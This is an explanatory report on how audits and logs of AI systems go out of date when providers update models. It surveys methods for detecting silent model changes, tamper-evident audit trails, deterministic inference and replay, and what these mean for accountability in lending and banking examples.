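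To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Limited numerical precision makes exact ties fairly common, although in theory they should almost never occur. The tester samples five of these inputs 50 times each to establish a baseline, then sends each one three times at each check.

The team found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how much they spent on the search. They chose relatively cheap endpoints, so the figure may differ for the most expensive models. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester cannot see the first token. In a separate trial, the team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with a 29 January entry in Together AI's changelog, which said that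 requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model would go to a 14-billion-parameter successor. The other seven have no such direct confirmation.

The table compares the methods on small changes. Costs are for hourly testing over a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The border-input figures come from a later experiment with nine models, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Method | What the tester needs | Yearly cost | AUC |
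|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text answers | $332 | 0.88 |
| Two-sample test | Text answers and a reference sample | $146 | 0.67 |
| Border inputs | Text answers at temperature zero, with the first token visible | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Log probabilities | An API that returns them | $0.14 | 0.92 |

The two-sample test does worse here than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, mostly because the changes tested here are much smaller. A full comparison of answers is still useful when an auditor cares about a particular task, since the two cheap methods use only the first token of replies to meaningless inputs.

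### Deliberate concealment

These tests work best when the provider doesn't try to defeat them. Cai and colleagues considered a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Asking the model its name is of little use, because models usually know at most their family name, and a system prompt can make them give a different one. Classifiers trained to recognise each model's writing style were right about half the time when distinguishing a quantized model from the original, which is no better than guessing.

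The two-sample test did poorly as well. For smaller models, it detected 8-bit quantization less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues' median of 77.4% also covers watermarks and coarser 4-bit quantization, which are easier to detect. A provider can also mix models, and the test did no better than chance when the quantized version of a larger model supplied only 20% of the answers. A provider could also recognise likely test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A constant stream of requests containing only the letter "x" would be easy to recognise, although Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught rerouting test prompts would suffer more damage than from an undisclosed update.

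Cheating of this kind is a practical concern with resellers, which offer access to well-known models through unofficial APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the two-sample test to three of them. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's API. The paper warns that a pass does not prove honest service, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sent. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model.

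The strongest protection that Cai and colleagues examined is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can prove which code and weights it is running. It requires the provider's cooperation, and customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. On a small Llama model handling 64 requests at once, it reduced total output by about 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. It is the only method described here that could attach proof of the model to an individual log entry, since the statistical tests all rely on many answers.

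The terms of service may hinder outside testing even when the provider has nothing to hide. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad clauses against competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause against competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. An academic who sends one letter an hour seems unlikely to lose access, but some terms would leave that to the provider's discretion.

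### From a detected change to an outdated record

An alarm from one of these tests shows that an endpoint's answers to certain inputs changed between two dates, but not which stored records are now misleading. For example, one of the 37 changes found through log probabilities occurred on a model served by the host Chutes. The returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts numbers to text. That would be enough to set off an alarm but would hardly affect a fairness audit.

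Missing a real change is more dangerous than reporting a false one. The safety classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 would probably never react to the letter "x", so a monitor that sent only that letter might have shown no change while old logs of programming help became less reliable.

The size of a detected change is only a rough guide to how much a model's accuracy has changed. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between the outputs of pairs of model versions with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The distance accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Two versions can fail the same problems in different ways, which makes the distance large and the difference in accuracy small.

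An alarm is therefore most useful as a reason to repeat the tests behind important records. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends grouping tests by type of risk, and its trials on several model versions suggest that these targeted tests catch declines that overall scores miss. A lender should rerun the fairness audit it relies on, or, if it relies on refusal rates, resend the harmful prompts used to measure them. The date of the alarm also helps separate log entries made before the change from those made after it.

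Every method needs a baseline collected before the model changed, so none can be started afterward. An ordinary event log is a poor substitute because it usually contains only one answer to each prompt, and the two-sample test requires several answers to the same prompt to measure how much they normally vary. An investigator who begins in September without samples from January may never find out whether the model changed in March.

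### Why providers change models in service

Providers have good reasons to change a model that customers already use. Correcting software faults alters the output, but a service that never changed would have kept Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, which at its worst affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Providers also have to update safety filters to counter new attacks, sometimes within days. More efficient serving lowers prices and waiting times. Redirecting an old model name to a newer model keeps customers' software working when it might otherwise stop on the day the old model is retired.

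Some changes are not the provider's decision. xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts three times in 2025, and the company blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other. Outside monitoring could help a provider catch such incidents sooner.

These reasons justify making changes, but they are weaker reasons for not recording the changes publicly. Providers could object that detailed notes on a safety filter would help people evade it. That is a fair objection to publishing the filter's contents, but not to publishing the date it changed. More disclosure would also bring compliance costs and expose providers to more audits, and Abraham and Bucknall expect resistance to their proposal for mandatory disclosure on these grounds.

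They also caution that a low score on the Scorecard is not evidence of misconduct. The Scorecard measures what an outsider can verify, and a company with a low score may keep excellent internal records. Meta scored 8 partly because its API was open only to a preview group or waiting list for some of the study, so the rater could not check several items directly. The scores also do not show that companies neglect safety testing. Six of the nine document new evaluations for major releases, but they do not connect those evaluations to the model that customers call. This seems to be mostly a choice about what to publish, since Together AI already lists the numerical precision of the models it serves and Replicate already publishes its hashes.

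## Keeping logs that can be read after the weights change

An organisation that holds its own model's weights can record each change as it happens, fingerprint every version and keep copies to run again, so it does not have to infer changes from the outside. But many organisations lack even a list of the models they use. Soto Valero cites a 2026 benchmark of 26 systemically important banks, in which fewer than half had a central, tool-based inventory of their AI.

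### A trail of events and approvals

In the earlier example, the lender's log contained only the name `credit-scorer`, so the ombudsman needed a separate list of releases to find out which weights had refused the January applicant. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that puts events, releases and the decisions behind them in one log. Small programs called emitters run inside the training software, deployment tools and servers, and write entries for events such as evaluations, deployments and changes of settings. Staff use a command-line tool to add human decisions: approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations (formal statements, for example that the training data were properly licensed).

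Every entry has the same core fields. They include the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. The identifiers link the entries to one another. The lender's March retraining might leave this trail:

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Dataset registered | Dataset `repayments-feb` |
| 12 March | Training finished | Model `cs-2`, dataset `repayments-feb`, fingerprint of the weights |
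| 13 March | Evaluation | Model `cs-2`, approval rates for men and women |
| 13 March | Approval | Model `cs-2`, head of credit risk, on condition of a new evaluation in September |
| 16 March | Deployment completed | Model `cs-2`, deployment `loans-web`, replacing `cs-1` |

The ombudsman can now filter the log for `loans-web` and see that `cs-1` was live on 20 January. A compliance officer could search for deployed models that have no evaluation under their own identifiers, since readers are most likely to be relying on outdated audits for those models. Organisations can also turn such checks into rules. In one example from the paper, a high-risk system must have a recorded approval before its deployment can be completed.

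Each log entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash. To check for tampering, an auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning, and the first mismatch shows where an alteration starts.

This protection is weaker if the organisation keeps the only copy of the log. Somebody who controls the whole file can rewrite an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. The organisation can guard against this by depositing recent hashes with an outsider, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services. The protection starts only when the outsider receives the hash. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), a study in which language models play economic games, provides checksums and external timestamps for its data. It acknowledges that these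 cannot rule out changes made before the data were sealed.

An audit trail can also span more than one company. A vendor that supplies a bank's chatbot may refuse to share its training logs, but it can publish a signed pointer to a log entry, with the version identifier and hashes. The bank's auditor can then check that both companies' records refer to the same model.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that this is practical. Connecting it to a common training program takes a few lines of code. They call the overhead modest but report no measurements, and they expect a busy service to generate millions of records. They also caution that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes. If complaints rise after 16 March, the lender can see that `cs-2` went live that day, but still has to find out whether the model caused the increase.

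### Measuring each update on fixed inputs

A trail of releases suits a model that changes a few times a year. Nagaraj designed a different kind of log for models that keep learning in use, assuming that nobody can store every state of a model with a billion or more weights. When the model is first validated, its owner and an independent validator agree on a reference set, a fixed list of inputs with the validated model's output probabilities for each. After every update, the new version processes the same inputs, and the software calculates how far its outputs have moved from the previous version's.

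The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference set of inputs x with possible outputs y, it is

δ = Σ_x Σ_y p_old(y | x) · ln( p_old(y | x) / p_new(y | x) )

The divergence is zero if both versions give identical probabilities. It becomes large when the new version gives a low probability to something the old version gave a high probability. Swapping the two versions changes the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

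The basic log entry, which Nagaraj calls an audit packet, contains δ, a hash of the model's state and the time. The hashes form a chain:

h_t = Hash(W_t, h_{t−1}, Hash(B_t))

W_t is the set of weights after update t, and B_t is the batch of data that produced the update. Each hash therefore depends on the current weights, the latest training data and the entire earlier history. In a test with ten updates, Nagaraj changed the weights at step 3 by 0.01, and all eight hashes from that step onward changed. A validator needs only the latest hash to detect a change anywhere in the history.

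Checking this chain means recalculating it, which requires the old weights. If the owner has discarded them, nobody can confirm what an old hash stands for. An owner who wants to use the chain as evidence should at least keep a copy of the weights for each packet.

The distance the weights have moved is a poor guide to how behaviour has changed, though it would be simpler to log. In the lender's formula, the March update changed the constant from 0.96 to 0.90 and the weight on debt from 1.00 to 0.70, a distance of √(0.06² + 0.30²), or about 0.31. A different update of the same size could leave both unchanged and raise the penalty for a missed payment from 0.10 to 0.41. An applicant with debts at 20% of income and one missed payment scored 0.66 in January and still scores 0.66 after the March update. The other update would reduce her score to 0.35 and turn an approval into a refusal. Nagaraj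 found the same problem in a toy model with 24 weights. When two changes were equal in size but differed in direction, one moved the outputs about 2.3 times as far as the other, as measured by KL divergence.

### Why the log should also measure from the audited version

Recording a packet after every update would produce too much data, so Nagaraj proposes adding up the step divergences and writing a packet only when the sum since the last packet passes a threshold. In a simulation of 500 updates, a frozen model generated no packets, a slow-learning model generated 29, and a fast-learning model generated 128.

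The weakness of this rule is that many small steps in the same direction can add up to very little. Suppose that the reference set consists of one applicant, whom the audited model approves with probability 0.80. Four updates reduce this to 0.60:

| Approval probability | Divergence from the previous version | Sum so far | Divergence from the audited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.0070 | 0.0070 | 0.0070 |
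| 0.70 | 0.0062 | 0.0132 | 0.0257 |
| 0.65 | 0.0056 | 0.0188 | 0.0542 |
| 0.60 | 0.0053 | 0.0241 | 0.0915 |

The applicant's chance of refusal has doubled, from 20% to 40%. The divergence from the audited model is 0.092, but the sum never reaches the 0.05 threshold that would trigger a packet. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so halving the size of each step cuts its divergence to about a quarter while doubling the number of steps. A more gradual drift therefore gives a smaller sum. If the same change happened in 20 steps of 0.01, the sum would be only about 0.005.

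The sum can also raise a false alarm. If a model's probability alternates between 0.80 and 0.75, the sum passes the threshold on the seventh change, although the probability has never been more than 0.05 from the audited value.

For models that update continuously, Nagaraj has another rule, which measures divergence from the last logged version and resets after each packet. In the example, this rule would trigger a packet at 0.65. But the next measurement would start from 0.65, so the log would soon contain divergences measured from different starting points. Two packets could mean that the model had moved twice as far away, or that it had moved away and come back.

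A fuller version of the packet includes a distance from the set of validated models, but it measures that distance between weights, which Nagaraj's own experiment shows is unreliable. The log should therefore also include the divergence between the current version's outputs and those of the audited version. The reference set already contains the audited model's outputs, so this takes one extra calculation and no extra data.

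The same weakness affects the proposed alarm, a standard statistical method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum). It calculates

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + δ_t − κ)

where κ is the divergence expected from a normal update. C stays near zero while updates are normal and rises when they are persistently larger. A lower threshold triggers 24 hours of testing alongside the live system, and a higher one requires a person's approval. In Nagaraj's toy model, the alarm responded within seven updates to an added drift, and within one when the drift was larger, with no false alarms in 150 simulated runs of 5,000 updates. The method is good at detecting a change of pace. With κ at 0.005, however, C would reach only 0.004 in the approval example, and with 20 smaller steps it would stay at zero.

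A reference set also becomes outdated. If the lender starts offering car loans in June, the January set will contain no car loan applications, so the measured divergence will not cover them. Nagaraj also proves that, at any finite measurement precision, some sufficiently small changes to the weights are undetectable by any telemetry of this kind, so it cannot replace periodic direct audits.

### What a replay needs

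Divergence figures measure how much a model has changed, but they cannot settle a dispute about a particular answer. An investigator can try to settle one with a replay, which means rerunning the logged input on the model that first handled it.

Consider the bank chatbot that recommended an unsuitable mortgage. It looked up current rates and eligibility rules in the bank's product catalogue before answering. If the investigator restores the old weights but lets the chatbot search today's catalogue, it may give a different answer because the rates have changed. The bank needs the text that the chatbot actually retrieved. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, lists what an exact replay requires. Adapted to the bank's case, the list is roughly this:

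- the weights, with a hash or version number
- the complete text sent to the model, including the system prompt, the formatting template and any retrieved documents
- the settings, such as temperature, random seed and maximum length of answer
- the versions of all the software that ran the model
- the type, number and arrangement of the processors
- the other requests that the server was handling at the same time, and whether it reused stored work from earlier ones

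An evaluation record needs this detail as much as an event record does. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 mathematics questions with different limits on answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the shorter limit cut off nearly every answer before the result. Verma also used three different rules to pick out the final number from one set of answers, and the score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. An auditor who repeats an old test without knowing these settings could easily mistake a difference in method for a change in the model.

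Verma stresses that even the full list does not guarantee an identical answer. When a replay fails, the list shows known differences from the original run, so an investigator can look for the reason.

### Why temperature zero may not be enough

Replays can differ even at temperature zero with a fixed seed, because computers round as they add, and the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

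A language model performs an enormous number of such additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why their order changes. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software orders the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so a logged answer can depend slightly on how many other people were using the service then, which a user cannot know or control.

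The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". A tiny rounding difference changes which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but every later token depends on that choice. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared a model's answers to requests processed one at a time with its answers to the same requests processed in varying batches. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

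Hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. In the common 16-bit format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary on that test and varied only slightly on others. They therefore recommend storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

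Not every difference in wording affects the outcome. Verma found that switching on prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier work on the shared opening of several prompts, changed between 34% and 47% of three models' answers to mathematics questions. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but 1% to 2% of all answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right. An evaluation can therefore give nearly the same average score when rerun even though some individual answers have flipped, which matters when a single answer decides something like a loan application.

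Rounding hardly matters for the lender's three-weight formula. A score of 0.46 might come out as 0.4600001, which is still a refusal. Rounding could change the decision only if the score were almost exactly on the pass mark.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the kernels, the low-level programs that do the additions, so that they always add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. The new kernels are slower because the usual ones choose the fastest order for each batch. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with an improved version of the new kernels, compared with 26 seconds normally.

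Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch slowed from 931 tokens per second to about 415. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a server could produce up to 74% less text. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay, using kernels written for one generation of Nvidia processors and a fixed set of software. These figures come from different models and workloads, so they can't be ranked against each other, but they suggest that the slowdown depends heavily on how much engineering goes into a particular setup.

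Zhao and colleagues rely on the fact that most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system processes each prompt alone, then uses dummy entries to fill every batch to a fixed size while it generates the answers. It produced between 15% and 324% more text in the same time than the fixed-order kernels. Gond and colleagues instead let the server generate text quickly, with results that can vary, and then check it in blocks of fixed size. Whenever the results differ, the server goes back to the last matching token. Only requests that need determinism are checked.

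The second approach would suit an organisation that wants to replay a small share of its decisions. The bank could apply it only to its chatbot's conversations about mortgage advice. It would have to choose these in advance, because if the original answer came from a server in the ordinary mode, a deterministic replay will give the same answer every time, but that answer may not match the one in the log.

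A deterministic mode may also not be fully deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, the way the server split up the prompt and its use of stored work. They compared the models' logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, and required every bit to match. Three of the four configurations passed every test with Llama-3.1-8B, but all four failed some comparisons in every test with Gemma3-4B. Many of these mismatches would be too small to change a word, so the test is stricter than most auditors need. The team's own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons and has a formal proof, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs.

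The guarantees also apply to only one setup. Zhao and colleagues state that theirs does not extend to other processor designs, kernel versions or number formats. A company that replays a 2026 decision on 2031 hardware should probably not expect an exact match, even with perfect records.

### Checking a log without an exact match

An investigator can often manage without an exact match. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check whether a logged answer is one that a given model could have produced, allowing for rounding. The log has to include the random seed. Many systems pick each token by adding random noise to the logits and choosing the highest total, and the seed determines the noise. The investigator gives the model the logged prompt and answer together and calculates, at each position,

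margin = highest total − total of the logged token

If the model would have chosen the logged token, the margin is zero. Suppose the logged token is "Queens", with a total of 5.30, and the investigator's computer gives "New" a total of 5.31. The margin is 0.01, which rounding could explain. A margin of 2 would suggest that different weights or settings produced the answer. In practice, the investigator averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with the normal variation between setups that use the correct weights and settings.

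In the team's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model from its 4-bit quantized version almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It was less reliable at detecting a small change in temperature when the two sides used different processors. Unlike an ordinary replay, the method feeds the model the logged text at every step, so one early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison. Processing a finished answer is also several times faster than generating one, but the investigator still needs the original weights.

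*IMMACULATE* (2026) similarly checks whether an answer falls within a numerical tolerance, on the grounds that exact reproduction is infeasible. That assumption is reasonable for a provider that runs the same model on several kinds of processor, but too pessimistic for a single fixed setup, where the lab got 1,000 identical answers.

### Retired models, storage and personal data

An outside investigator cannot run any of these replays if the weights are gone or, as with Anthropic's retired models, available only to the developer. A bank that uses a model through an API cannot archive the weights.

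Such a bank can still replay its own software. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* comes with a program that verifies all 4,916 of the study's main runs without calling a language model. For some runs, it rebuilds each prompt, finds the matching recorded answer by its hash, and recalculates what the surrounding software did with it. In the mortgage case, such a check could reveal that the bank's own program had misread a sound answer from the chatbot, but it would not show whether the model would have given the same advice again.

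Organisations that hold their models' weights should find it feasible to keep every released version, though Nagaraj is right that keeping the weights after every step of continuous learning is infeasible. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. If its developer released a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done at its fastest, a year's 1,750 versions would need about 245 terabytes. A company that can afford to retrain such a model so often can presumably afford the storage. The lender's model has only three weights, so every log entry could include them all.

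Personal data are a harder problem, because the details needed for a replay are often ones an organisation should not keep. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging hashes and redacted summaries by default, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which uses language models to look for hazards in engineered systems, stores only hashes of its prompts and responses unless the user asks it to store the full text.

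A hash can confirm that a document produced later is the one the model received. If a customer has kept a copy of the conversation, the bank can check it against the hash. But nobody can recover the text from the hash, so if every copy is gone, the conversation can't be replayed. Hashes can also leak information. If an entry could contain only "approved" or "refused", anyone with the hash can hash both words and see which one matches, unless the organisation adds a secret random value before hashing.

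An append-only log is meant to be permanent, but a customer may have good reason to want their data removed. Organisations usually handle this by keeping the text outside the chain and putting only its hash inside. They can then delete the text without breaking the chain, but they can no longer replay that case. Similarly, if a user's conversations went into training batch B_t and the company later deletes them, an auditor can no longer recalculate the batch's hash from the data. An organisation choosing how long to keep the full text is therefore partly deciding how long its answers should remain open to challenge, though the law also sets some minimum periods.

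### What hashes and hardware proofs establish

If two files of weights have the same hash, they are for all practical purposes identical, but the hash doesn't show how the model behaves. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), ten registrations of one model all produced the same fingerprints. Yet when the model processed the same input repeatedly on a GPU, only 16 of 20 repeat answers matched the first answer token for token.

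A different hash is equally uninformative about behaviour, since doubling all the lender's weights and its pass mark would change the hash but none of the decisions. Nagaraj's packet also contains a divergence because hashes cannot measure the size of a change.

A hash in a log entry also doesn't prove that the model with that hash produced the answer. The organisation's own software writes the entry, so the hash could be wrong by accident or because someone falsified it. Hardware attestation, in which a trusted execution environment signs a statement of what it is running, solves this problem, but only for what the statement covers. An attestation of the weights alone, for example, would have been the same before and after Anthropic added the new safety classifier to Claude Fable 5.

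Cryptography can provide similar evidence without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. The model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights, a kind of hash, and later proves mathematically that an answer was computed with those weights. This is currently far too slow for routine logs. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the calculation, in this case five of 163 parts. For a model with 70 billion weights, one run still took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent recording the calculation in a form the proof could use. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights, so an outside auditor could do it.

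Even perfect proof of which model is running doesn't show whether that model treats applicants fairly. Someone has to test it and record the same hash in the test report and the log. If the hash in the lender's September entries doesn't appear in any evaluation, the compliance officer knows that the January audit tested a different model, and can use the reference set to find out how much the two differ.

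## How outdated records weaken accountability

If a regulator asks about a lender's September decisions and the lender's only fairness audit tested its January model, the lender has to justify those decisions without any test of the model that made them. Facchini uses public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. The lender's forum could be a regulator, a court or an ombudsman.

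The argument that audit drift weakens this relationship runs as follows:

1. An organisation that is accountable for an AI system has to explain the system's decisions.
2. It explains them from stored records.
3. After an update, those records describe an earlier system.
4. Nothing in the records shows that they have expired.
5. Therefore the organisation has no evidence that covers some of its decisions, and neither it nor the forum may notice.

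### How well the argument holds

The duty to explain is clearest when a company builds its own model. Facchini cites Kirsten Martin's view that firms are responsible for the algorithms they develop, even if nobody can trace how those algorithms reach a decision. A bank that buys a chatbot did not develop it, but customers will still complain to the bank. Up-to-date records wouldn't guarantee accountability in either case. Diakopoulos points out that an audit only produces information, which a forum then has to understand and use.

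Organisations can also explain themselves without test results or logs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes governance audits, which rely mainly on interviews, documents and walkthroughs of procedures. These audits' findings stay current longer than model test results because companies rarely change who has the authority to approve a release. But a governance audit could establish only that the head of credit risk approved the lender's March model, and it would take a test to find out whether that model treats women fairly. Records of individual decisions often lack the detail needed to explain them, even before anything changes. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt or thresholds behind a particular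 result.

After any update, the old audit describes an earlier system, but often the change makes no difference to the result. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) provides rare figures on this from 714 public machine-learning projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that divides the work into stages, from preparing data to evaluating the model. To save time, the tool reruns a stage only if something on that stage's list of inputs has changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 saved changes to these projects. In 3.3% of them, the tool would have kept at least one old result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. They checked 40 of these cases by hand and judged that in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result. These public projects may not resemble those in industry, and the study covers development, not models in service.

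Evaluation results were the most likely to be out of date. One example comes from the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which publishes the software that produces its initial home valuations. In January 2024 the office corrected a line in the script that calculates how uniform and fair the valuations are. The script was missing from the list of inputs, so by default the tool would have kept the old fairness statistics. The replay found outdated results being reused in 83 of the 264 changes before the office completed its input lists that August, and in none of the 141 after. This doesn't show that the office relied on a wrong figure, since its staff could have forced a rerun.

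Most current records don't show when they expire, but they could. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) compares AI governance with aviation and finds no AI governance document that states the conditions under which it expires, so by default these documents stay valid forever. Under DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, the applicant has to demonstrate that an approval still holds. New York's bias audits expire after a set time, regardless of whether the model has changed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes adding a machine-readable list of changes that void an evaluation, such as the removal of a critical control or a model change that can alter the tested behaviour.

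A list of inputs to check protects only against changes that somebody thought to include. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release check that verifies who signed each test result, how old it is and which versions it describes. It stopped eight of nine simulated faults and manipulations but missed a change to the definition of the groups compared in a fairness test. That definition was not on the list of inputs, so the check accepted the old fairness result.

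### Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring

Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring sets out when an audit result can go on serving as evidence. It has two dimensions. One is where the audited property resides, which may be a single model or a whole class of models. The other is who controls changes to the model. The examples in this table are illustrations:

| | The accountable organisation controls changes | A provider controls changes |
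|---|---|---|
| Property of one model | A lender's own model has a fault caused by its repayment data | A model behind an API has a fault that its successor lacks |
| Property of a class of models | A bank hosts an open model that shares a common bias | Models from several providers share a common bias |

Facchini's data concern only the last case, a shared bias in models that a provider controls. The theory makes four propositions about it:

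- **Class persistence:** the property persists when the provider changes the model.
- **Object-bound expiry:** evidence about one specific model expires through version drift or product drift, whether or not the property persists.
- **Unobservable expiry:** the accountable organisation and the forum get no sign, from the audit or from the model's answers, that the evidence has expired, and providers have no duty to warn them.
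- **Misanchored accountability:** the organisation ends up explaining a model it does not control, with evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

Facchini discloses that the theory came after the first two waves of data, so the comparisons between 2025 and 2026 are not an independent test of it. The 2025 audit was originally a study of whether a founder's characteristics affect investment decisions. Facchini did record one prediction before its data, on 18 October 2026, that every model would favour founders from elite universities on every pitch. Strictly, this prediction failed, because three of the 36 combinations were exceptions.

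How precisely an auditor describes a property also affects whether it belongs to one model or to a class. The preference for elite universities persisted across the models Facchini tested, but its size varied. An auditor who has tested only one model cannot know which parts of the result will hold for its successor. An outsider cannot tell from a single response that an audit has expired, but someone who has saved many old answers can sometimes detect a change in the model.

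### How many decisions an audit covers

The size of the gap in the evidence can be expressed as a proportion:

coverage = decisions by versions that somebody audited / all decisions in the period

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a month, has its model audited on 1 January and updates the weights on 1 March. The lender may rely on the audit for the whole year, but it covers only the 20,000 decisions made in January and February, about 17% of the year's 120,000.

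Later tests can raise this figure because an audit covers all the decisions made by the version it tests, including earlier ones. If the lender commissions another audit on 1 July and the March version is still running, the new audit also covers the decisions made since 1 March. The table separates the evidence that existed when the lender made its decisions from the evidence it had by the end of the year.

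| Updates and audits after 1 January | Coverage at the time of decision | Coverage by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Update on 1 March, no new audit | 17% | 17% |
| Update on 1 March, audit on 1 July | 67% | 100% |
| Updates on 1 March and 1 May, audit on 1 July, March weights deleted | 67% | 83% |
| Update on 1 March, after an audit of the new version | 100% | 100% |

If the lender updates the model once and audits it in July, 40,000 applicants receive decisions from the new version before anyone has audited it. If the audit finds bias, the lender can still review those cases, but some applicants may already have lost a house. If the lender has replaced and deleted the March version, no later audit can cover its 20,000 decisions.

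Nobody can calculate the share of decisions made by the audited model if the log contains only the name `credit-scorer` and the lender kept no list of releases. Other evidence may narrow the range. If saved answers show that the model changed once, between 1 February and 1 June, the January audit covers between 10,000 and 50,000 decisions, or 8% to 42%. A bank whose provider can update the model without notice may have no evidence to narrow the range.

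Even with low coverage, the remaining decisions may have been fair. If the lender reran the January test cases on the March model and the approval rates were the same, the old result would still hold for those cases. Until someone runs this test, the lender is only assuming it holds.

### Past decisions and annual audits

Past records are enough to review a refusal in January, provided the lender can identify the version that made it. A fairness complaint about a refusal in April needs a record of the model running then, but in this example nobody audited that model. Both cases involve what Diakopoulos calls retrospective accountability, which assigns responsibility for something that has already happened. Prospective accountability concerns harm that somebody should prevent, and it requires evidence about the system now in use.

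Many industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* considers annual audits suitable for governance and stable infrastructure, but warns that other findings may lose relevance months before the next audit. Auditing everything more often would be expensive, and the model could change again before the auditors finished. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with very high uncertainty, that even the least demanding outside audit of a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take from a few weeks to a few months.

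*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors review governance once or twice a year, review training and releases when they happen, and monitor API behaviour continuously. A certificate would name the model version and safety settings it depends on, and would lose its status after a material change. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should require a new certification.

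This is better than a fixed annual date, and it doesn't have to mean repeating every test. In the projects Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied, reusing results avoided 83.4% of the work. When they automatically added every code file a stage imports to its list of inputs, the share of changes with outdated reuse fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, and reuse still avoided 81.6% of the work. The method requires access to the code, so a customer who uses a model through an API could apply it only to their own software.

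### Auditing a class of models

Facchini suggests auditing a property across a provider's successive models, so that the evidence still applies when one model replaces another. This would work fairly well for a regulator who wants to know whether language models tend to favour elite universities. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a fund's current tool keeps the bias below a set limit, since the size of the bias changed between models. Auditors would also have to add each new model to the sample before anyone could be sure it behaves like the others.

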